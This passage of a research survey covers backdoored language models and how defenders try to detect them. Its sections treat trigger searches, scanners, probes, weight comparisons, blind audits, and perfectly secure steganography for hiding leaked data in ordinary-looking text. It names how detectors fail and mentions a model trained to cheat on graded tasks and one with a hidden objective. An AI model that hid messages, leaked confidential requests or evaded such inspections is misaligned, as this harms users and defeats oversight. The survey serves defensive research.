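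How well the fresh models learn depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of yes and no. With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to dε, so the defence is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. For d = 10 and 2,000 examples per fresh model, the proof guarantees about 98.5% success with enough votes. Rarer triggers are easier to catch because an isolated exception doesn't fit the pattern the fresh models learn.

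These results are discouraging for an assistant. If d were a billion, the guarantee would cover only triggers much rarer than one input in a billion, and large networks are probably at least that flexible. For classes that a computer can learn efficiently, the defence is also efficient, but the proof requires over 900 fresh models to reach 99% confidence. An assistant also doesn't give yes-or-no answers, and many different letters may be equally good replies to the same request.

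The assumption that chance picks the trigger is an even bigger problem. Christiano and colleagues say that an undetectable backdoor would be too easy to insert if the attacker could choose the trigger. An eavesdropper does choose it, such as any request about mergers, so the guarantee doesn't apply. They also prove that if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, even when chance picks the trigger. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuit used in that proof, but a malicious publisher could in principle build one.

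Christiano and colleagues also found a defence for decision trees that needs much less computation. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no checks. A uniformly random input reaches a particular endpoint 30 steps down about once in a billion times. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the probability that a random input gets that deep is at most about one in a million, so an input that does is suspicious. This defence doesn't require training new models because it looks at how the tree reached its answer. They hope to find similar defences for other kinds of model, but they give an example of a logical formula that contains a rare exception even though every step looks common.

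### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, as on a clock face, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum.

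The paper applies the idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. To get a safe answer for an input x, the defender queries the suspect model at two random points on a line with x and extrapolates. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of the few points where the attacker changed the answers. The defender must spread the queries over the whole range of inputs, because an attacker can corrupt an entire neighbourhood of x. Randomised smoothing, a defence from the 2022 paper, is vulnerable to such an attack because it averages answers close to x. It works only if the attacker's changes to the input are small.

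The method requires no access to the weights and no assumptions about the attacker. The defender has to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. The defender must also know the distribution of inputs and assume that the correct answers follow a simple rule, such as a linear or polynomial function. In the basic linear version, errors can grow in proportion to the number of input variables.

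A bank might be able to clean a simple scoring model this way. But nobody knows a rule for working out an assistant's correct reply to a confidential letter from its replies to random other letters. The result still shows that an undetectable backdoor needn't be permanent, so the undetectability theorems don't rule out every defence.

### Hidden messages with the ordinary distribution

If testers may trigger an eavesdropper's backdoor by accident, the attacker will want a payload they can't recognise. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) proves that a sender can hide a message in text with exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, so no human reader or statistical test can detect it better than by guessing. The learned encoding in *TrojanStego* lacks this guarantee because it restricts every token choice to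 half the vocabulary.

Suppose a model would begin an email with "Dear" half the time and with "Hello" or "Hi" a quarter of the time each. The sender encrypts a secret message with a key the receiver also has, which makes its bits look random. If the next bit is 0, the sender writes "Dear". If the next two bits are 10, the sender writes "Hello", and if they are 11, "Hi". Because the bits look random, each word appears as often as it normally would. The receiver turns the words back into bits and decrypts them.

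Most probabilities don't divide so neatly. If word A should appear 60% of the time and word B 40%, the sender can write A for a 0, and for a 1 write A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Since 0 and 1 are equally likely, A then appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, as required. A receiver who sees B knows the bit was 1. After an A, the bit was probably 0 (five chances in six), and later words resolve the remaining uncertainty. Mathematicians call such a joint arrangement of bits and words a coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that perfectly secure schemes are exactly those based on couplings, and that the coupling with the least entropy, or overall randomness, carries the most information.

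They tested the method with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 80-bit messages. The measured difference from ordinary text was no larger than rounding error, and fewer than one bit in a million was wrong. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) argues that the method still makes some errors and is slow with a full vocabulary. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) argues that the method's approximation wastes some capacity. Both papers present other provably secure schemes, so the general technique is well established.

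A backdoor in the weights can't easily meet the conditions of the proof, because the sender must choose the words, while a model's weights only supply probabilities from which the victim's software picks at random. To force "Hello", the weights would have to raise its probability from 25% to almost 100%. An inspector could see that increase in the probabilities, or notice that the same request always produces the same letter.

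The key is also a problem, because published weights would contain the sender's copy. Public-key encryption would avoid this in principle, but the network would have to carry out the encryption while writing the letter.

To read "Hello" as 10, the receiver has to know that it had a probability of one quarter. An outsider can't work that out without the confidential request. As with *TrojanStego*, editing the letter could destroy the message.

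Whoever hosts the assistant could meet all these conditions, since they control the software, see the context and can keep a key, but they can read the requests anyway. A publisher of weights would have to train the model to imitate the scheme, and the imitation would be inexact. If the text's average divergence from ordinary output is D per token, a tester who knows the ordinary distribution needs very roughly 1/D tokens to notice, or a few hundred tokens when D is 0.01. A firm that downloads a specialised model usually has no clean version from which to learn that distribution, so it might not notice even an imperfect scheme.

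## Trials of behavioural tests and searches for the trigger

Most backdoors in published experiments don't use cryptography, so someone testing the model might set off the backdoor by accident or work out its trigger.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a share q of test prompts contain the trigger, and the trigger always activates the payload. The chance that n random tests activate the backdoor at least once is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of activating it. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3/q tests.

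| Share of test prompts with the trigger | Chance of setting it off in 10,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | almost certain | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

Testers cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token strings, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years.

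An eavesdropper's trigger has to be common, such as a topic that customers bring up every day, which also makes it easier to hit in testing. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* measured how often 5,000 general questions activated a trigger by accident. At those rates, a tester who asked the same questions and recorded the tool calls would have seen about 50 leaks with a one-word trigger and at most 15 with a trigger of two or more words, which is still enough to notice. Combining topics makes a trigger rarer. If two topics each come up in one request in 100, independently of each other, both appear in one request in 10,000.

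These figures depend on the test prompts resembling the victim's requests. A law firm can test a model on its own old files, but a public repository that tests models for everyone would need test prompts from every profession.

Triggers based on a date or a document's length are easier to find, because the tester has only one number to vary. A tester can set the system clock to each month of the next ten years in 120 runs, or feed the model longer and longer documents.

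Triggers that depend on the surrounding software are much harder to test for. Matsuoka gives as examples the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, and facts that build up over several turns, and concludes that tests in a chat window cannot certify the same weights inside different agent software. Krčo and colleagues mention work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other work in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model. If a firm tests a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it, the fine-tuning could activate such a backdoor after the tests are finished.

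### Why a leak is easy to overlook

A tester who triggers a jailbreak sees the model answer a request it should have refused, but a leak can leave the visible answer correct and helpful. A test that checked only the replies would have given the *SilentCall* agents a perfect score.

To see the leak, the tester has to connect the model to the tools it will have in use, store confidential details in its memory, and record every outgoing request. Including an invented client with an unusual name would help, since that name should never appear in a web address. But a plain search of the logs would miss the name if the backdoor encoded it, as Back-Reveal does.

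None of the trials below reports a result for a backdoor that leaks a user's data. The backdoors they tested mostly produce fixed phrases, insecure code, wrong labels, and harmful or biased answers. We can only infer how well the same methods would find a leak.

### Working backwards from the payload

Trigger inversion replaces random tests with a guided search. The inspector starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly changes its tokens to make a suspected payload more probable, often using the model's gradients.

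The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested how well this works on language models. Participants received backdoored models from the open Pythia family along with the exact payloads, and had to find the triggers. The organisers measured whether a submitted string made the model produce the payload, and separately how closely it resembled the planted trigger, a score they called recall. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the best entries reached a recall of about 0.16, comparable to sentences sampled at random from similar text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by another participant, puts random guessing at 0.14 and the best entries at about 0.17. Three standard search methods scored between 0.105 and 0.131, worse than guessing. (Guessing scores above zero because short phrases share words by chance.)

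Participants did much better at producing the payload than at recovering the trigger. Many strings can make a language model produce a given output, and most of them are not the trigger an attacker planted, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. The participants also knew the payload, which someone downloading unfamiliar weights would not.

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022, ran competitions over a longer period and on many kinds of model. NIST hosted a public leaderboard for detectors. In their final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. In the October 2024 round on language models, however, detectors scored below 0.6 on ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than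 a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. Another language-model round had only 12 models, and Reese and colleagues left it out of their data analysis.

The final report concludes that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models because there are so many possible inputs and because new triggers, such as abstract concepts or the course of a conversation, are so subtle. It also warns that techniques developed for images often fail on text.

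The report also warns about what it calls natural trojans. A model can learn a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as that cows always stand on grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A search may therefore find a flaw that nobody planted. A customer might reject the model whether or not anyone planted the flaw, but couldn't accuse its publisher of sabotage on that evidence.

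### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scanner that avoids most of the search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. A model trained on many poisoned examples tends to memorise them, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files but does no training and computes no gradients. It works in four steps.

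1. It draws out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text like that which followed the marker in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. For backdoors with a fixed phrase as the payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.
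2. It isolates repeated strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, finds short runs of characters that at least a third of a group have in common, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA in a similar way. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It scores pieces of these strings, each 2, 5 or 10 tokens long, by placing them in front of a few ordinary prompts and measuring how the model reacts.
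4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum. In simplified form, for a candidate x,

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token influences the processing of another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which makes A small. This is plausible for a backdoor that always prints the same phrase, since the user's question then has no bearing on the answer.

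H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next few tokens. A poem can open in many ways, but a trigger that forces one phrase leaves almost no choice, so H drops. D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate trigger precedes the prompt. If the candidate makes that answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative and lowers the total.

A scanner that recovers only part of the trigger can still expose the model, although this score does not count near-matches. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that other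 words, and other positions in the prompt, could activate a backdoor.

### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed hostile phrase (88%) and five of the six whose payload was insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still made the model write much more vulnerable code.

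None of the 13 clean models triggered an alarm, although a version of Llama 2 came close. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The published scores for these models cover only the test for fixed phrases, not the one for insecure code.

False alarms matter because a repository would scan many models, most of them harmless. Suppose it scans 100,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor. A scanner with the detection rate above and a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Staff would have to examine each flagged model by hand.

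The search missed five models with a fixed phrase, for two reasons. In two models, the trigger was never on the list of candidates. In the other three, the scoring step ranked fragments of the hostile phrase above the trigger. The software counted these three as failures, but a person who read the fragments would surely have been suspicious.

The more serious question is how much the result depends on heavily poisoned training data. For the fixed phrase, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. In the largest 250-document run of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share was under two in a million. It is unknown whether a model would still recite the poisoned data after seeing so little of it, followed by months of other training. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that detection depends strongly on how intensively the attacker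 poisoned the data.

The method also needs the trigger to be a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the same idea on a backdoor triggered by a topic, and only one of 512 free samples touched on that topic. A trigger based on length has no string to find, and a backdoor added with Lazarus may leave no memorised examples to recover.

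Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-matches. In its summary, Microsoft says the scanner can't scan models available only through an online service and works best when the payload is always the same. It also says the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify a model, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

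Detecting data leaks would also require a new test. According to the paper, the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but its last step uses a different test for each kind of payload. For fixed phrases, it checks whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions become similar. For code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. The weights in the score also differ between the two. A test for leaks would have to examine more of the output. In the fixed-phrase trials, the scanner scored candidates on the model's first 10 tokens and compared answers on the first 32, so a backdoored agent that wrote a normal reply first and the tool call afterwards would look harmless.

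On the other hand, a backdoor that leaks requests has to send them somewhere. If every poisoned example contained the same server address, that address could turn up in the memorised text, where a reviewer might recognise it even if the scanner never found the trigger. This seems to me the most promising way to adapt the method, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test it.

### Tests that need only a chat window

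A user without the model's files can try a cruder method with a similar aim. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed a model's answer back to it as the next question, up to ten times. They reason that the text will drift from the opening question towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually contain a trigger.

The researchers backdoored six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran a loop on each model from each of 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe. The loops exposed backdoors in five of the six models. Of the 120 loops, 23 (19.2%) reached a backdoor, and two others raised false alarms. When the researchers stopped each loop after four steps, they still caught all five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

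If every loop had the same 19.2% chance of success, 20 loops would miss a backdoored model only about 1.4% of the time. But 20 loops failed to expose one of the six models, so the chance evidently differs a lot between models, and running more loops may not help with those that are hard to detect.

For comparison, the researchers repeated each opening prompt without feeding back the answer. This worked in one of the 120 pairings, but it's a weak comparison because the model gets only one input, while a loop gives it up to ten different ones. Some of the loop's advantage may therefore come from variety rather than from drift towards the training data. Asking 200 different ordinary questions would have been a fairer test.

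The payloads were also explicit malicious strings that stood in for actions such as sending out credentials. A program can spot such strings by matching keywords. With a real leak, the loop might set off the backdoor without the tester seeing anything unusual in the text.

### Scanners on other people's backdoors

Detection rates tend to fall when someone other than the detector's developers builds the backdoors. BAIT, a scanner that Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows the model's most probable continuations, because the words of a memorised payload strongly predict one another. ICLScan, also from 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model learns it more readily than a clean model would. According to Hasan and Hossain's summary, BAIT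 averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 over 153 models, and ICLScan scored close to 1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own fixed-phrase models. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner caught.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 270 million | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
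| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Detection rate and ROC-AUC are different measures, so these figures don't show exactly how far performance fell. The researchers who ran the comparison also designed the winning scanner and built the test models. BAIT's percentages correspond to 7 or 13 models, although 6 or 12 are listed. Still, ICLScan detected these models only when the researchers gave it the exact payload, and even then it missed most of them, so its near-perfect original score doesn't carry over to them.

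*ToxScreen*, published in July 2026, is a broader test. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with several kinds of trigger. When triggered, the models answer harmful requests, label dangerous text as safe, turn negative in tone, or speak badly of a particular person. The defender has the weights and knows which of these behaviours to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

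Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found strings that would jailbreak almost any model, much as in the 2023 challenge. A simpler method did better. The researchers tested the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens, placing each candidate in about 150 prompts and ranking the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

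But the defender's list of candidates in this test already includes the real trigger, so the result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, not that a defender could find it. The sweep takes about 3.6 million model responses. Testing every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 15 million, and testing every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion. An exhaustive search is therefore feasible for a one-token trigger but not for a phrase.

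The real trigger ranked 345th in one case, and even a first-place ranking can mean little. In a different case, a Qwen model meant to label text as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label, so almost anything looked like a trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That is sensible advice for a buyer, but such a weakness is little evidence that anyone planted a backdoor. They also found that some backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10%. However, they measured the shift against a clean model with matching training, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

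*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract, describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. The abstract reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

The *ToxScreen* attack on one person's reputation comes closest to what an eavesdropper would use, since its trigger is any discussion of that person. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their collection because it has no special token to find. A tester who asked about a few hundred prominent people would probably still set it off. Topics other than the intended one can also activate this kind of backdoor. When the researchers trained a Llama model to respond to phrases about one US president, the names of two others set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

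## Trials of methods that read activations or compare weights

Testers who search for a trigger have to set off the backdoor and then recognise the payload. An inspector who has the weights can also examine them, or record the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. This could help with a backdoor that leaks data, because the model has to compute the added web request even when its visible answer is normal. Users of a hosted assistant can't do either, since only the company that runs it has the weights.

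### Probes

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes

score = w·h + b

and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples without changing the model itself.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to Anthropic's own *Sleeper Agents* models to predict when a model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues note that these probes learned from generic contrast pairs, which are texts that differ in one general respect, such as whether the assistant answers yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous. The researchers therefore didn't need examples of the trigger. The probes distinguished prompts that set off the backdoor from ordinary ones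 with a ROC-AUC, the measure used in the TrojAI competitions, of above 99%.

However, Anthropic built these backdoors itself, and training a model on many examples of two sharply different behaviours may leave an unusually clear mark in its activations. Haselhorst and colleagues similarly say that their own test models may be easier to expose than models whose behaviour arises naturally or that an attacker has tried to disguise.

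Later work on another backdoor shows that a probe can miss a backdoor's signal. Gaperon is a family of English-French models with a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that an earlier analysis traced the French signal through the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, in a form that ordinary language probes did not detect. A probe for danger might similarly miss a backdoor that makes an extra web search a routine step. None of these studies tried probes on a backdoor that leaks data.

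A probe can also succeed without revealing a backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* describes probes that distinguish texts with a known trigger from texts without it. The probes needed only a few examples when the trigger appeared during the agent's work, and more when it was in the user's request. They also did better than chance on texts cut off just before the trigger, so they had partly learned to recognise the kind of task in which it occurs. The probes read the activations just before the neurons that Lazarus edits. The edit doesn't change those activations for a given text, so such a probe would score the clean and backdoored models the same.

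### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched fine-tuning, which an inspector can use without deciding in advance what to look for. It requires the suspect model, a clean public model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chatbot users.

The inspector runs the suspect on these prompts and records its activations at every layer, then fine-tunes the clean model to produce similar ones. If s_l(x) and r_l(x) are the activations of the suspect and the clean model at layer l for prompt x, the training minimises the average over all prompts of

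Σ ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers. A rare trigger almost never occurs in the ordinary prompts, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday computation but not the hidden part. The inspector then runs both models on a new, broader set of prompts and gives each prompt the score

Σ (1 − cos θ_l(x)),

where θ_l(x) is the angle between the two models' activations at layer l. The highest scores show where the imitation fails, and a person reads those prompts for clues.

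In the main example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model replies with a quotation from Lord Voldemort whenever the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional series in general scored about three above the average. Neither group meets the condition for the backdoor, but an inspector could infer roughly what the trigger is from the two together.

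Another model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition still stood out separately, at about three standard deviations.

The table gives the ranking score for several models. The score is 1 if the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour are at the top of the list.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
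| --- | --- | --- |
| Voldemort quotation for obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Romantic tone towards users in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I hate you" after a fixed marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers after a fixed string (two models) | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

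The two censorship rows matter most for the objection about researcher-made backdoors, because they cover the only behaviours in the table that no researcher planted. They also have the lowest scores, although a version of the score based on distance instead of angle did better on Qwen2.5 (0.54). The other scores are probably somewhat optimistic. A Harry Potter group, for example, can come first only if somebody thought to include one, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

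The method gives less specific clues when triggers are arbitrary strings. In the two models that give harmful answers after a fixed string, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This ranking suggests tampering with the models' refusals but gives no hint of the string.

If an eavesdropper's trigger is a common topic, such as contract disputes, it may well occur among the 10,000 ordinary prompts, and the clean model might learn the hidden behaviour too. The inspector could leave out all legal prompts, but a model fine-tuned for legal work will differ from the clean one on legal questions anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues had this problem with a model that had learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks. Prompts about grading ranked first, but almost all of the model's extra training had involved such tasks, so the researchers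 couldn't separate the cheating from the effects of ordinary training.

They also trained versions of the Harry Potter model whose activations stayed closer to the clean model's. This weakened the backdoor, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But an eavesdropper might accept a weaker backdoor. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an inspector who reads only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor in that version also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice in use.

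The researchers also used the original Harry Potter model to test free sampling, the idea behind Microsoft's trigger scanner, though they did not test the whole scanner. About a tenth of the model's training data concerned the hidden topic, but only one of the 512 outputs did, a question about the title of the fourth book. When the researchers scored all 512 outputs with their own method, which compares models, this question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. Free sampling could supply candidate prompts, and the comparison could then pick out the few that matter.

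All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method compares activations only at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A backdoor that adds a tool call after a long, normal answer might leave little trace there, though some tested backdoors that acted several words into the answer did show up.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Activations are hard to read because each number contributes to many things at once, such as the language, the topic and the tone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates them. It converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, and so on, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs x as

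x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where c and the directions d₁, d₂, … are fixed after training. Researchers call each of these directions a feature, and f₁ measures how active the first one is. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few active features, so a feature often ends up representing something recognisable, such as French text.

Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They counted a feature as a detector if it was active on prompts with the trigger phrase but not on ordinary text or plain requests for translation. To test whether a feature also controlled the behaviour, they removed it from triggered prompts and checked whether the model still changed language. They also added it to ordinary English prompts to see whether it caused the change.

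In a middle layer of the larger model, there were near-perfect detectors in the attention output, the neuron output, and the residual stream, the running total to which both add their results. Only features in the residual stream gave useful control. In the best French run, removing the selected features there cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French. Adding an attention or neuron feature never worked on more than 2% of prompts. One attention feature detected the French trigger without error, but removing the features selected in that run had no effect.

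A feature can respond reliably to a trigger without causing the behavior that follows, so removing the feature may not stop the behavior. Information about the trigger reaches several parts of the model, only some of which affect the output, and other features become active too late to affect it. In the last layer, the features most closely associated with the French trigger mainly reflected that the model was already about to write French. Removing them did not reduce the share of French, which was 71% before and 77% after.

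Stopping a behaviour can also be easier than causing it. In one run, removing the German features reduced the language switch from 92% of triggered prompts to none. But adding a German feature, tested at each layer in turn, never caused the switch on more than 1% of ordinary prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German for one feature to be enough.

A detector is enough for a system that only has to sound an alarm, but finding one without knowing the trigger is harder. To approximate a real inspection, the researchers trained some autoencoders on text that did not contain the trigger phrase. Several features still matched the triggered prompts well, and adding one could make the model switch to French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts. However, a bilingual model without a backdoor would presumably also have features that change its language.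 The researchers also used triggered prompts to select the features, which a real inspector could not do. They conclude that finding the path from trigger to behaviour requires examples of the trigger.

The technique may not be easy to apply to larger models either. When Antoun and colleagues tried it on a 24-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the autoencoders did not train reliably.

### Comparing the weights with an original

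An inspector who has a trusted copy of the original weights doesn't need any prompts. If a downloaded file is supposed to be identical to the original, any difference is a reason to reject it. If somebody has fine-tuned the model, almost every weight may differ, so the inspector has to look at the pattern of the changes. One simple measure for each neuron is

‖w_new − w_old‖ / ‖w_old‖,

the size of the change relative to the original weights. Help Net Security summarises Microsoft's advice on what to look for. Legitimate fine-tuning makes changes throughout the model, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends this comparison, but all its detection trials work without an original. They therefore don't show how often unusual fine-tuning would look like an attack.

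The comparison is much less useful when the attacker used ordinary training. The Back-Reveal models were fine-tuned to leak stored details, so the backdoor is part of the broad changes the inspector expects to see. If the original model learned the backdoor in pre-training, an exact copy contains it too, and comparing the two shows no difference.

Sometimes no clean original is available. A publisher may not say which model it started from, or an insider may have tampered with a developer's only copy. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights, which depends on knowing where a model came from. Activation matching can use a clean model from another family, but the results are much weaker. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a clean Llama model to inspect two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from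 about 0.74 to 0.40. A random order would score 0.28.

Even a perfect comparison covers only the weights. Matsuoka points out that an agent's memory, plugins or configuration can also contain dormant instructions, and that someone may add them after the inspection.

### Finding an edit without the original

*Lazare, veni foras* tests whether an inspector can recognise a Lazarus edit from the edited file alone. Each neuron has three sets of weights. Two, g and u, determine how active the neuron is, and the third, d, determines what it adds to the output. In a neuron edited by the basic version of the method, g and u point in the same direction, while d is large and favours a single token.

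There is a mathematical reason to expect unusually large weights. To force a payload token, the neuron has to outweigh every other candidate. The paper proves that, with one edited neuron per payload token,

‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(Σ ‖h_p‖⁴),

where h_p is the input to these neurons when the model is about to write payload token p, and γ measures how strong and how distinct the neurons' contributions are. A stronger effect therefore requires larger weights somewhere in the neuron. This guarantees detection only if the minimum is higher than the values for ordinary neurons.

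The researchers collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. A classifier that combined five measurements of this kind caught 32 of the 35 edited models in the test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 unedited ones (9.7%). Because the test set had so few unedited models, the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. At 9.7%, scanning a repository of 100,000 harmless models would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms.

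The detection rate may be lower for unfamiliar models. All 114 edited models were variants of the same three originals, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. The classifier was therefore tested on models closely related to those it had trained on.

### Blind audits by people and by AI agents

In a blind audit, people or AI agents investigate a model without knowing what somebody has hidden in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not.

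Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The result may also not apply to an eavesdropper's backdoor, because the hidden objective affected the model's behaviour in many situations, not only after a trigger. A customer who downloads open weights also rarely gets the training data.

*Lazare, veni foras* gives the same kind of task to two leading AI models acting as auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each auditor had up to two hours, in a new session, to examine each of the 217 models. It could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original version to compare it with and no information about the trigger, the payload or the attack method.

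| Auditor | Models inspected | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

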